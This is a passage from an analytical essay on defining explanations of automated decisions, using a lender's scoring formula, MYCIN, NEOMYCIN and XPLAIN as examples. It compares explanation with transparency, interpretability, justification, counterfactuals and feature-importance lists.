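The agent has to generate the description itself, which excludes a letter from a clerk who has read the log, even if every figure in it is right. The description can state what the agent relied on without giving the steps. Molina accepts a list of the input features that contributed most to a result, so the lender could write "mainly your debts, and also a late payment" and leave out the pass mark and the arithmetic. More elaborate explanations give a chain of reasons. In Molina's own loan example, the system refuses the loan because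 a debt level of 65% exceeds a 40% limit and the applicant's monthly income is below 2,000 euros. Molina also allows counterfactual explanations, such as saying that a debt level of 35% would have led to approval.

The third difference is that the description must allow the user to understand. The user doesn't have to succeed, so an applicant who throws the letter away unread has still received an explanation, but a log in machine code wouldn't be an explanation for most people. Molina treats accuracy as a separate matter, which a developer who knows the internal processes has to judge. This makes the definition slightly inconsistent, because a false description can't help anyone understand what the agent relied on. Molina still calls fluent accounts from language models "explanations" even if they don't match the models' internal logic.

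### The definitions compared

The entries for Schank and Achinstein follow Rosenfeld and Richardson's summaries.

| Definition | Product or process? | Must it be true of the internals? | Must the recipient understand? | Is a contrast required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giboney and colleagues | Product: a description | Yes on a strict reading of "description" | Not specified | No |
| Gregor and Benbasat | Product: a declaration | Not specified | It is the aim | No, but there must be a misunderstanding or difference |
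| Schank | Not specified | Not specified | It is the aim | Implied: what happened against what the person expected |
| Van Fraassen | Product: an answer | Only if the question concerns them | Not specified | Yes |
| Miller | Both | It should give causes of the decision | It is the usual aim | Yes, though often unstated |
| Achinstein | Process with a product | Only if the request concerns them | It must provide the requested knowledge | No |
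| *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* | Understanding in the text, product in the formula | No, faithfulness is a separate measure | Yes in the text, no in the formula | No |
| Sokol and Flach | Process | Yes, to some degree | Yes | No, but people prefer one |
| Molina | Product: a description | Judged separately | It must be possible | No |

Only some of these definitions require an explanation to be about the program's internals. A lender who adopted Achinstein's definition could satisfy applicants without telling them how the program works, as long as none of them asked about that.

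### Can a correct description fail to explain?

The most serious objection to the descriptive definition is that a description can be entirely correct and still explain nothing. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is causal attribution, not necessarily explanation, because most lay users couldn't interpret the chain however it was presented. Sokol and Flach's oversized tree is an example, as is a printout of the billions of operations that an image classifier performs on one picture. If a printout that nobody could read in a lifetime counts as an explanation, the definition seems to miss the purpose of explaining.

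Defenders can reply that understanding is a test of how good an explanation is, not part of what the word means. People say "she explained it to me twice and I still didn't get it", which would be a contradiction if explaining required understanding. *A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation*, which draws on research on expert systems, defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from a respondent to a questioner, and the word "successful" leaves room for explanations that fail. Leaving understanding out of the definition also lets researchers study whether a description is true separately from whether people understand it. If understanding were part of the definition, an experiment could never find that an explanation had failed to produce it.

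The reply works for the applicant who struggles with percentages. It works less well for the printout, because a developer could hand one over and claim to have met a contractual duty to explain, even if badly. Adding one requirement to the definition would exclude the printout but not the letter. The description must be in terms that its intended recipient can understand, whether or not a particular reader does.

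Miller's work suggests another version of the objection, which this addition doesn't answer. The applicant may understand every word of the letter and still not know why the neighbour got a loan, because the description, though true and clear, answers a different question. The best response is that an explanation is always of something in particular. The letter explains how the program reached 16, not the difference between the two applicants. Anyone describing a reasoning process therefore has to know which result, or which difference between results, the recipient wants explained.

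### Agreement among researchers

Recent work shows little sign of a common definition. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 user studies and found that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably, and that the field lacks a unified definition that researchers can apply in practice. Its literature searches ended in January 2024, so it offers little evidence about definitions published since. But in August 2026 Molina wrote another new definition to suit the framework of a single paper.

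Zhang and colleagues also counted the words in the definitions they collected. In the definitions of "explanation", the words "decision" and "recommendation" each appeared 10 times, "understand" and "user" each 7 times, and "describe" only 3 times. These counts are at best a rough guide because they don't show how a word was used. "Justification" appeared 3 times, for example, but those definitions may have either included justifications or ruled them out. The reviewers also sorted the words by role, listing "understand" among the goals of an explanation and "describe" among the ways of achieving them. This fits the view that the purpose of explanations is understanding, although the sorting was the reviewers' own and the original definitions may not have separated goals from methods so clearly.

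## Which part of the reasoning is described: steps, strategy or underlying knowledge

People who agree that an explanation describes a reasoning process can still disagree about which part it should describe. Southwick sorts reasoning explanations into three kinds. A reasoning trace explanation gives the steps that led to a conclusion. A strategic explanation gives the plan the program followed in choosing those steps. A deep explanation links the result to a causal model, a stored account of what causes what in a subject such as engines or infections.

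Southwick's example is a program that diagnoses car faults. It has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die, and it could explain this conclusion in three ways.

| Kind | Message to the driver, paraphrased | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | You said the engine spluttered, and a coughing engine may mean a faulty filter. | The rules it used and the driver's answers |
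| Strategic | An engine has three subsystems to check. I began with fuel because the symptoms pointed there. | A stored plan for ordering the checks |
| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails. | A causal model of the engine |

The trace links spluttering to a faulty filter but doesn't explain why they go together. The deep message explains why, but it doesn't mention the spluttering or anything else about this diagnosis. If the engine had never spluttered, the driver could find that mistake in the trace but not in the deep message, which would be equally true of any other car with a clogged filter. The deep message describes only how engines work, so unlike the first two messages, it can't be wrong about the program.

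### MYCIN: a record of steps

According to Southwick, MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid that printed an English translation of the rule the program was considering. This was insufficient, so the developers added a stored history of rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this a "history tree" in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. For each goal, the tree shows whether MYCIN asked the physician or tried rules, which rules succeeded and why the others failed.

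In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. A second WHY brings up the higher-level goal, identifying the organism. MYCIN also displays the rule it is applying and the facts it has already established, including that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen).

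HOW moves down the tree through the steps that succeeded. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program displays a rule that gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic on MYCIN's scale of evidence. When she asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, the output is "You said so", with the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN can also use its record of failed rules to answer some contrastive questions. If the physician asks why it did not reach a certain conclusion, MYCIN reports why it could not use the rules that lead to that conclusion.

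MYCIN could only explain what its rules contained. *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter on the system's history, notes that the algorithm for choosing a therapy was originally written as ordinary program code, which the explanation routines could not use. Explanations of the rules also had gaps. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order the developers had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true reason could be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

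The alcoholism rule also shows how a reader can misunderstand an accurate trace. The rule concludes that certain bacteria may be causing a patient's meningitis if, among other conditions, the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The rule's author put the age condition first so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. But the trace prints both conditions in the same form, so a reader could easily take being over 17 as evidence for those bacteria.

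### NEOMYCIN: a stored strategy

Clancey ran into these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students have to solve the next case themselves, so they need to learn an approach as well as the steps in one solution. MYCIN's approach was to establish that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then to consider particular bacteria. But this approach existed only in the order of the conditions inside the rules, so MYCIN could follow it but couldn't describe it in its explanations.

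Randall Davis, who developed MYCIN's explanation facility, had already experimented with meta-rules, which are rules about the order in which to use other rules. Under one meta-rule, if the patient has a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules that mention one group of bacteria, the Enterobacteriaceae, before rules that mention another, the gram-positive rods. This order is based on the principle of considering common causes first, but the principle isn't part of the meta-rule. A student who memorised the meta-rule would therefore learn only what to do about pelvic abscesses, not other infections.

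NEOMYCIN was a reorganised version of MYCIN that stored such principles. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe its key idea as representing a diagnostic strategy explicitly and separately from the medical knowledge. Its meta-rules refer to medicine only through general labels, such as "unusual causes", and a separate classification of diseases supplies the particulars. One meta-rule, which follows the one for common causes, is to pursue any unusual causes. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes, finds three groups of bacteria, and investigates each in turn.

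When a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN can reply that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history. MYCIN would have cited a goal and a rule. In *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling distinguishes concrete explanations of strategy, which refer to the current problem, from abstract ones, which state a principle that also applies to other problems. Abstract explanations are useful for teaching.

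NEOMYCIN's strategic explanations describe its reasoning process because the meta-rules they report determine which questions it asks. Clancey contrasts this with MOLGEN, a program that planned laboratory experiments with DNA. MOLGEN's strategy was to look for differences, sketch an abstract plan from them, and refine the plan, but its designer encoded this strategy as numerical priorities. An explanation facility could therefore have reported only that one task had a higher priority than another. The designer could have added a sentence about the strategy by hand, and it would probably have been true, but only as a report of the designer's intentions.

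Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit. For example, only the order of its meta-rules made it compare diseases at the same level of the classification before going into subtypes. Clancey also says that none of the systems he compared, including NEOMYCIN, represented the knowledge that justifies its rules. Lacave and Diez, however, say NEOMYCIN had explicit causal knowledge. Both claims can be true if NEOMYCIN stored which diseases cause which findings but not the mechanisms behind those links.

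### The tetracycline rule

In April 1975, a few months after joining the MYCIN project, Clancey wrote an essay about why one of its simplest rules was so hard to understand. The rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under seven (under eight in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, 1982). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

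Clancey distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that underlie a rule. The table applies this distinction to the tetracycline rule, partly following Southwick's summary, and to a rule that links steroid treatment to certain bacteria in meningitis patients.

| Kind of knowledge | Tetracycline rule | Steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: when to use the rule | Consider side effects before prescribing a therapy | Consider factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
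| Structural: the categories that organise the rules | The condition is the patient's age, and the conclusion is a reason against a drug | Steroids belong to the factors that weaken a patient's defences, which suggest unusual organisms |
| Support: why the rule is right | The drug discolours children's teeth | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

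Southwick matches structural knowledge with trace explanations, strategic knowledge with strategic explanations, and support knowledge with deep explanations. The first match is loose because MYCIN produced traces even though much of its structural knowledge was missing. Clancey notes that MYCIN's knowledge base did not explicitly include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Suppose MYCIN rules out tetracycline for a five-year-old. A trace would accurately list the child's age, the rule and the conclusion, but it wouldn't explain why a five-year-old should avoid the drug. Southwick writes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations", and more thorough logging wouldn't help here because MYCIN doesn't contain the reason.

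The missing reason matters when a physician has to decide whether to break the rule. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a young patient but the infection might, so the physician may have to prescribe the drug and accept the damage to the teeth. The trace gives her no basis for this decision, since it would look the same if the rule were there because the drug was deadly to children.

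A program's designers also have to decide how much of the reason to give. Clancey breaks the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children into a chain: the drug in a child's body binds in growing bone, this discolours the teeth, discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body, and so the drug is not prescribed. An explanation could expand any of these links, eventually as far as the theory of chemical bonds. But most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug discolours teeth, and nobody needs to be told why that is undesirable.

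### XPLAIN: a program with its reasons attached

William Swartout designed XPLAIN to improve on the explanations of an earlier program that advised physicians on treatment with the heart drug digitalis. He had software write the advice program and record the reasons for each part, rather than adding reasons to finished rules. As Southwick describes it, the designer first supplies a domain model of facts and causal relationships, and a set of domain principles. Each principle has a goal, a rationale that links it to the domain model, and a prototype method for achieving the goal. A module called the Writer starts from the program's overall goal and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches basic programming operations. It records this process for later explanations.

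The lender's scoring program can illustrate Swartout's method, although he did not build such a program. Suppose the domain model contains the fact that people who have paid late before are more likely to default. One of the principles is to deduct points for anything that makes default more likely, and it includes a method for setting the number. The Writer produces the line of code that deducts 10 points per late payment, and records the fact and the principle behind it. If an applicant asks why late payments lose points, the explanation software can use this record to answer that people who pay late default more often.

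XPLAIN produced answers in English by combining the Writer's record with the domain model, the principles and a trace of the current run. Its designer could also mark steps as suitable only for certain kinds of user, so that a physician wouldn't have to read about operations needed only to make the program run.

The software still cannot give a reason for anything the designer entered in the domain model as a basic fact. If the applicant asked why people who pay late default more often, it could not answer unless the designer had anticipated the question.

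### Does a deep explanation describe the reasoning?

Once the Writer has finished, the lender's program runs just as it did before, deducting the points for late payments without looking up anything about defaults. If someone then deleted the fact "people who pay late default more often" from the domain model before the application, the applicant would still score 16. It is therefore doubtful whether that fact describes the program's reasoning at all.

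On one reading, the statement is a justification rather than a description of the program's reasoning, because it supports the program's conclusion by showing that the rule is sensible. Southwick's own logical example fits this reading. To explain the rule P → R deeply, he splits it into P → P′ and P′ → R. In the wet dog case, P′ could be "water is falling on the garden", which links "it is raining" to "the garden is wet". But the program went straight from P to R, and Southwick suggests that P′ might have to come from another database.

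Clancey describes a program that produced this kind of explanation for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the facts in each rule as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, reproduces and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus* bacteria was that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible. MYCIN's reasoning went directly from alcoholism to the bacteria, with no step involving the lungs.

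The human experts may not have used this knowledge in their reasoning either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey concludes that causal principles don't drive medical reasoning, though physicians use them to make sense of unusual findings and to check afterwards that a diagnosis fits. Even a false reason can be useful. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps people remember the rule.

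On the other reading, a deep explanation describes an earlier part of the same reasoning. In XPLAIN, the Writer consulted the domain model to produce the program's steps. If the fact about defaults had been missing when the Writer ran, the program would have had no deduction for late payments, and the applicant would have scored 26 and got the loan. The explanation can also be wrong about the system, since the record might show that the deduction came from a different fact. Moore and Paris (1991) support a similarly broad view in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, where they say that an explanation must accurately reflect a system's knowledge as well as its reasoning. To ensure this, software should build the text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems, because text that a programmer wrote in advance may become inaccurate when the system changes.

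The second reading is reasonable for XPLAIN, but it combines two processes. The Writer reasoned from the domain model to a program, and the program later reasoned from an applicant's figures to a refusal. A deep explanation describes the first process, so it doesn't count as a description of the reasoning process if that term means only the steps from this applicant's input to this output. The lender could avoid confusion by telling the applicant both how the program reached 16 and why its designer made late payments count.

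For MYCIN, the second reading is much weaker because nobody recorded how its authors arrived at the rules. Clancey came to a similar view. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues saw support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he was calling such accounts "post-hoc design rationales". These help people interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it later, but they don't prove that the rule is correct. He adds that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against the same rule.

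The problem disappears if the program itself reasons through the causes. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) describe a prototype that uses causal rules both to draw its conclusions and to explain them. A car program built this way would include the petrol's failure to reach the carburettor as a step, so its trace would contain the deep explanation. But in Clancey's view, causal reasoning is often an inefficient way to diagnose ordinary cases. Many of the causal steps can't be confirmed directly, so the program has to assume they happened.

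Michael Wick and his colleagues treated reasoning and explaining as separate tasks. According to Lacave and Diez, Wick's group argued that people explaining how they solved a problem leave out some steps and sometimes add arguments that played no part in the solution. Their prototype, REX, took clues from an expert system's reasoning and built a justification around them using separate explanatory knowledge. The result may be easier to follow, but unless the software marks the additions, the user can't tell which parts describe the system's reasoning.

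### Agents that explain themselves by goals, beliefs and plans

A robot on a long mission must explain many decisions rather than one diagnosis. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "explainable agency" for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. The paper focuses on agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no interaction, and answer questions afterwards.

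Suppose a delivery robot plans to cross a bridge, finds a barrier, takes a tunnel instead and arrives late. Langley and colleagues would require it to be able to do four things. It must explain its plan, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each, such as that the bridge would be faster than the tunnel. It must report what it did, either in outline or turn by turn. It must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done if the tunnel had been closed too. Finally, it must express all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

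This requires a much larger record than MYCIN's history tree. Langley and colleagues call this record an episodic memory. It holds the states, actions and values the agent considered while planning, a trace of what it did, the unexpected events that made it change its plan, and its reasons for choosing some alternatives over others. The robot could use it to give both trace and strategic explanations. To explain why the bridge is normally faster, the robot would also need background knowledge about the roads.

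In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. The closest were agents for simulated air combat and small military units. These agents recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what they would have done in other circumstances, but they reacted to events using knowledge they had been given and did not make their own plans.

Langley and colleagues don't require an agent to use human concepts internally, as long as it can report in those terms. How much translation this involves depends on the agent's design. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes deliberative agents, which have an internal model of the world and plan ahead, from reactive agents, which respond directly to stimuli without one. Many deliberative agents use a belief-desire-intention design, which explicitly represents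 the agent's beliefs about the world, its goals and its intentions. If the delivery robot has this design, "I took the tunnel because I believed the bridge was closed" can report a stored belief that its planner actually used.

Some deliberative agents also produce explanations for their own use. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, an agent that compares what it observes with what it expected from its plan. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation, such as a hidden factor in its surroundings, and may then choose a new goal. The explanation is scientific in Southwick's sense because it is a hypothesis about the world. It is also a step in ARTUE's reasoning, so an accurate account of why ARTUE changed its goal would have to include it.

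A reactive robot might reach the tunnel by turning right whenever its sensors detect an obstacle. Sado and colleagues note that post-hoc methods can generate explanations without following the reasoning that led to a decision, so software could attach the sentence about the bridge to this robot's behaviour. The sentence would sound just as natural, even though the robot has no stored belief about the bridge. A supervisor who took the sentence literally would expect the robot to avoid the bridge the next day, but it would drive up to the barrier again.

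## How an explanation differs from transparency, interpretability, justification and disclosure

Besides explaining why it refused a loan, a lender that wants to be open about the decision could publish the formula its program uses, report how often the program is right, defend its policy on debts, or release a document about the past loans used to set the formula's weights. People call all of these transparency, and some call all of them explanation. If an explanation is a description of a reasoning process, most of them are not explanations.

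### The disagreement over words

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) lists several terms whose precise meanings often diverge, and notes that the meaning of "transparency" seems even more opaque than the rest. Some of the works it reviews use "transparency" for a low-level property, which a system has if users can see some of its inner state. Others use it for a broad concept that covers both interpretability and explainability.

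In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference papers from 2007 to 2016 in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for words such as "explain" and "interpret". These words sometimes referred to probing how a system works in general, and sometimes to relating a particular input to its output. The search was crude because it only matched word fragments and looked at nearby words. The ambiguity still matters, because an applicant who asks about one loan may receive a leaflet about the whole scoring scheme.

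Researchers who define the terms also define them differently.

| | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | Users can study and understand how the system mathematically maps inputs to outputs | The system produces its own line of reasoning for the user | A precondition of interpretability |
| *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* | The system offers some representation of its logic, accurate or not | The user can understand the system's logic | The representation is easy to understand and matches the logic |
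| Čyras and colleagues | Someone can assign meaning to the system's parts | The system produces details or reasons that make it easier to interpret | No settled meaning |

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, illustrate the difference between interpretability and explainability with a linear regression that predicts a country's population. The model is interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can see how the data lead to the result. But its weights probably mean nothing to a layperson, so it becomes explainable only when software turns them into an intelligible message. The lender's program is also interpretable but not explainable if the lender publishes the formula and sends the applicant only the word "refused". Miller treats the two terms as equivalent, which leaves no simple way to describe such cases.

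Čyras and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic of a system and explainability an active one. When people find an object X hard to interpret, an explanation gives them another object, X′, that is easier to interpret. If X is the lender's formula, X′ is the letter. The applicant still has to interpret the letter, so an explanation makes interpretation easier but does not replace it.

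Doran and colleagues distinguish providing an explanation from enabling users to form one. Many systems produce words or pictures alongside their output, such as labels for the objects in a photograph, and leave users to work out how these relate to the result. Doran and colleagues call such systems "comprehensible". They argue that comprehensible and interpretable systems only enable explanations, and that users with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently.

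Here, transparency is the umbrella term for access to information about a system. Interpretability means that a suitably skilled person can follow a system unaided, while an explanation is something that a person or program supplies, so a system can have one without the other. The lender's program is interpretable even if nobody ever explains a decision to an applicant, and a developer can supply a sentence about a network's reasoning even if nobody can follow the network itself.

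The broad sense of transparency also fits the law better. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, European regulation treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability and human rights, whereas researchers in explainable AI tend to treat it as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself. But the broad sense makes "transparent" less informative. Rosenfeld and Richardson call a system transparent when its displayed logic matches its real logic, while in the broad sense the word means only that some information is available, without specifying what kind.

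### Access to the system itself

People who can inspect a model see the process itself rather than a description of it, so there is no separate account that could be wrong. The model covers every case and all its internals are visible, but readers have to do all the interpreting themselves. An auditor with the lender's program can also run it on thousands of invented applicants and compare the results, which a letter about one refusal would not allow.

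Doran and colleagues use the word "opaque" both for systems that a vendor keeps closed to protect its property and for systems whose code gives no insight into their reasoning. These problems need different remedies. The lender's program is opaque to the applicant only because the lender keeps the formula secret, so publishing the formula would solve the problem. Publishing a large neural network would end the secrecy, but the network would be just as hard to understand.

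Publishing the code alone may reveal even less. The code that runs a neural network can be short, because it mostly multiplies, adds and passes the results to the next layer. What the network has learned about loans is in its weights, so someone who has only the code doesn't have the steps that led to the refusal.

A program can also be hard to follow as a whole even when each of its parts is readable. Čyras and colleagues give the example of constraint programming, in which a program searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. They say some of these techniques can count as interpretable even though their workings are difficult to explain. A timetabling program might have conditions that anyone can read, such as "no teacher has two classes at once", and still try millions of combinations before it reports that no timetable exists.

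### Confidence scores and accuracy figures

A confidence score estimates how likely a particular output is to be right. The lender's program doesn't produce one. Its 16 is a points total, and the program would give the same refusal at 24.

Suppose the lender switches to a learned model that puts the applicant's chance of default at 85 percent. This figure is useful if about 85 in every 100 applicants who receive it would default. A loan officer could then review the less certain cases by hand. But one model might base the figure on debts and another on postcodes, so the officer would know how much to rely on the output without knowing what produced it.

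An accuracy figure describes the past results of a whole system. It does not show how the system works internally, and readers need to know how the figure was measured. Measuring accuracy is particularly hard for lending programs, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A claim that the program is right in 90 percent of cases can only come from approved loans, unless the lender has also lent to some people whom the program would have refused. A figure based only on approved loans offers little evidence about a refusal.

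### Justifications and cited sources

A justification gives reasons for accepting an output. Gyevnar and colleagues describe it as teleological, meaning it refers to a purpose instead of a mechanism. In their example, a self-driving car justifies stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe, without explaining how it reached that decision from its input. Rosenfeld and Richardson add that a justification needs no connection to the system's logic, so developers can produce one even for a system that nobody can interpret.

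This makes justifications easy to provide but hard to use for finding mistakes. If the lender says only that people with heavy debts often default, the applicant has no reason to ask about late payments, and so won't find out if one on their record belongs to somebody else.

A justification can still be more relevant than an explanation. An applicant may accept that the program deducted 24 points for debts but object that a lender shouldn't penalise debts so heavily. Evidence about default rates would address this objection, but describing the subtraction again wouldn't.

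Cited sources are references that a system attaches to its statements. For example, a customer might ask a bank's chatbot why it doesn't lend to people with high debts, and the chatbot might answer with a link to the bank's lending policy. The link relates to that one answer, and the customer has to read and interpret the policy to check whether it supports the answer.

A citation doesn't show that the system relied on the source. A language model could write an answer first and find a suitable document afterwards. Other systems search for documents before they answer, and their logs can show that the source was part of the model's input. That is a fact about the process, but it doesn't establish whether the source affected the answer. The source may fully support the claim even if the model would have written the same sentence without it.

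### Documents about a system

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to do badly. They may publish a similar document about the training data. These disclosures cover the whole system and are mainly useful to buyers, auditors and regulators. The disclosures may outline a model's design, but they don't describe how the model reached a particular result.

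A document on the lender's training data might report that few past borrowers were self-employed. A self-employed applicant would then have some reason to doubt the score, but couldn't tell whether the shortage had made the deduction for debts too large or too small. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explainable AI has neglected training data and should explain how a dataset's properties affect the way a system works. Such an explanation would go further than listing the properties.

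Such a document can be more useful than an explanation when a system's output is wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it gives users good reasons to accept its output as correct, and accountable if it lets people assign blame for a wrong output. Suppose an analyst set the weight of 0.8 using loans from a severe recession, when people with debts defaulted unusually often. Every figure in the letter to the applicant would be accurate, but nothing in it would show where the weight came from. A record of where the data came from and who chose them would help an investigator find the cause of the error.

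At the other extreme, a disclosure may reveal only that AI is involved. The EU's AI Act has "transparency" rules for systems that interact directly with people and for deepfakes, among other things. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's overview, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A company that tells customers they are chatting with a machine meets this kind of transparency duty without revealing anything about how the machine produces its replies.

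### One refusal in six forms

The table compares six things the lender could give the applicant. The default rates and the details of the training data are invented.

| Form | What the applicant receives | One case or the whole system? | Does it reveal internals? | Who does the interpreting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare output | "Refused" | One case | No | The applicant, with nothing to go on |
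| Score | "16" | One case | One value, without the steps that led to it | The applicant, who needs the pass mark and the formula |
| Published formula | The equation and the pass mark of 25 | Whole system | Yes, all of them | The applicant, who has to put in the figures |
| Description of the steps | "You started with 30 points. Your income added 20, your debts took away 24..." | One case | Yes, in ordinary words | Mostly the lender |
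| Justification | "People with debts like yours default twice as often as people without debts." | Borrowers in general | No | The applicant, who has to guess whether the program used this |
| Document on training data | "We set the weights using 20,000 loans from 2015 to 2020." | Whole system | No, only where the weights came from | An auditor or other specialist |

Only the description of the steps is clearly an explanation. The formula contains everything an applicant needs to produce an explanation, but the lender hasn't produced one. The score is part of the process, since the program compared it with 25, but it doesn't describe how the program reached that value.

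The forms also fail in different ways. A lender could send an applicant the wrong letter. A published formula might be out of date because the lender has since changed the program. The justification could be false because the default rates are wrong, even if the program ran correctly.

### From three inputs to billions of weights

In the loan case, publishing the formula reveals nearly the same information as describing the steps. An applicant who can do the arithmetic can put 40, 30 and 1 into the formula and reconstruct the whole letter. An applicant can also work backwards from the letter to the formula. According to the letter, an income of 40,000 added 20 points and a debt ratio of 30 percent took away 24, so an applicant who assumes that points change in proportion to each figure can divide to get the weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The lender therefore can't send this letter and expect to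 keep its formula secret.

The two begin to differ if the formula has 300 terms, each with a name such as "months at current address". An analyst could still look up what any term does. But few applicants would read 300 lines, so the lender's letter would have to be selective, perhaps listing the five terms that lowered the applicant's score the most. The letter would be easier to read than the formula but would leave out most of the terms, so neither could replace the other.

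A neural network with 10 billion weights can be fully transparent without being interpretable. The weights are too many to read, have no names, and don't work independently. In the lender's formula, a late payment lowers the score by 10 points whatever the applicant earns. A neural network mixes its inputs in one layer after another, so the effect of a late payment can depend on everything else in the application, and a reader usually can't look it up in any single weight.

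Someone who downloaded these weights could reproduce the refusal exactly and save every intermediate value, but still be unable to write the applicant a letter explaining it. Publishing the weights would satisfy a law that required only publication, but not one that required an explanation.

### What a counterfactual reveals

A counterfactual is a statement of how the output would have differed if the input had been different. "With a debt ratio of 18.75 percent or less, and everything else the same, we would have approved your loan" is true of the lender's program, because 30 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 25. The lender could find this out without reading the formula, by rerunning the program with lower and lower debt ratios until the answer changed.

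The counterfactual does show that the program uses the debt ratio, since changing only that ratio changes the answer. But it doesn't show how the program uses the ratio or what else matters. A second lender's program might ignore income and late payments and approve anyone with a debt ratio of 18.75 percent or less. It would refuse the same applicant, and the same counterfactual would be true. If the applicant's income then rose to 58,000 and the debt ratio stayed at 30 percent, the first lender would approve the loan and the second would still refuse it.

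Several counterfactuals together reveal more. Suppose the first lender adds that an income of 58,000 would have been enough, and so would a record with no late payments. Suppose the applicant also knows that the program adds and subtracts weighted terms. The applicant is short of the pass mark by some unknown number of points, g. Reducing the debt ratio by 11.25 percentage points would make up g, and so would raising income by 18 thousand:

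11.25 × (weight of debt) = 18 × (weight of income) = g

The weight of debt must therefore be 18 ÷ 11.25 = 1.6 times the weight of income, which matches the real weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The late payment gives only a lower limit. Removing it makes up at least g, so it costs at least as much as 11.25 percentage points of debt. (The true figure is 12.5.)

The applicant still can't work out the score, the pass mark or the actual weights, because doubling every number in the program would leave all three counterfactuals true. The applicant also needed to know that the program adds weighted terms to set up the equation.

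Someone also has to choose which counterfactual to give. An income of 46,000 with a debt ratio of 22.5 percent would have reached 25 too, as would many other combinations. Čyras and colleagues say that such explanations may need to consider which alternatives the user can attain.

A counterfactual is not an explanation under a strict reading of the descriptive definition, because it describes how the output depends on the input but leaves out the reasoning steps. This is true even when the counterfactual is all the applicant wants to know.

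### What a list of influential features reveals

The lender could instead write that the most important factors were "your debts, your income and a late payment, in that order". A list like this seems closer to a description of the process than a counterfactual is, since it covers everything the program considered. But its meaning depends on what the lender means by "important".

The next table ranks the same three features by three measures. The third measure needs a point of comparison, so suppose the average applicant earns 50,000, has a debt ratio of 25 percent and no late payments, which gives a score of 35.

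| Measure of importance | Late payment | Debts | Income | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one unit in the formula | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Late payment |
| Points added or taken away in this case | −10 | −24 | +20 | Debts |
| Points gained or lost compared with the average applicant | −10 | −4 | −5 | Late payment |

All three rows are correct, but they rank the features differently. The late payment is first by weight and last by points in this case. Income comes second in the lender's list because it added 20 points, so an applicant who read the list as reasons for the refusal would misunderstand it. Income counted against the applicant only in comparison with other people.

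A list that gave each feature's direction and number of points, along with the starting points and the pass mark, would contain the same information as the lender's letter. A list without these details doesn't describe how the program combined the features. For a neural network, the lender would also need a method to estimate each feature's share, and Gyevnar and colleagues warn that different methods can give very different explanations of the same data.

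### The European Court of Justice on formulas

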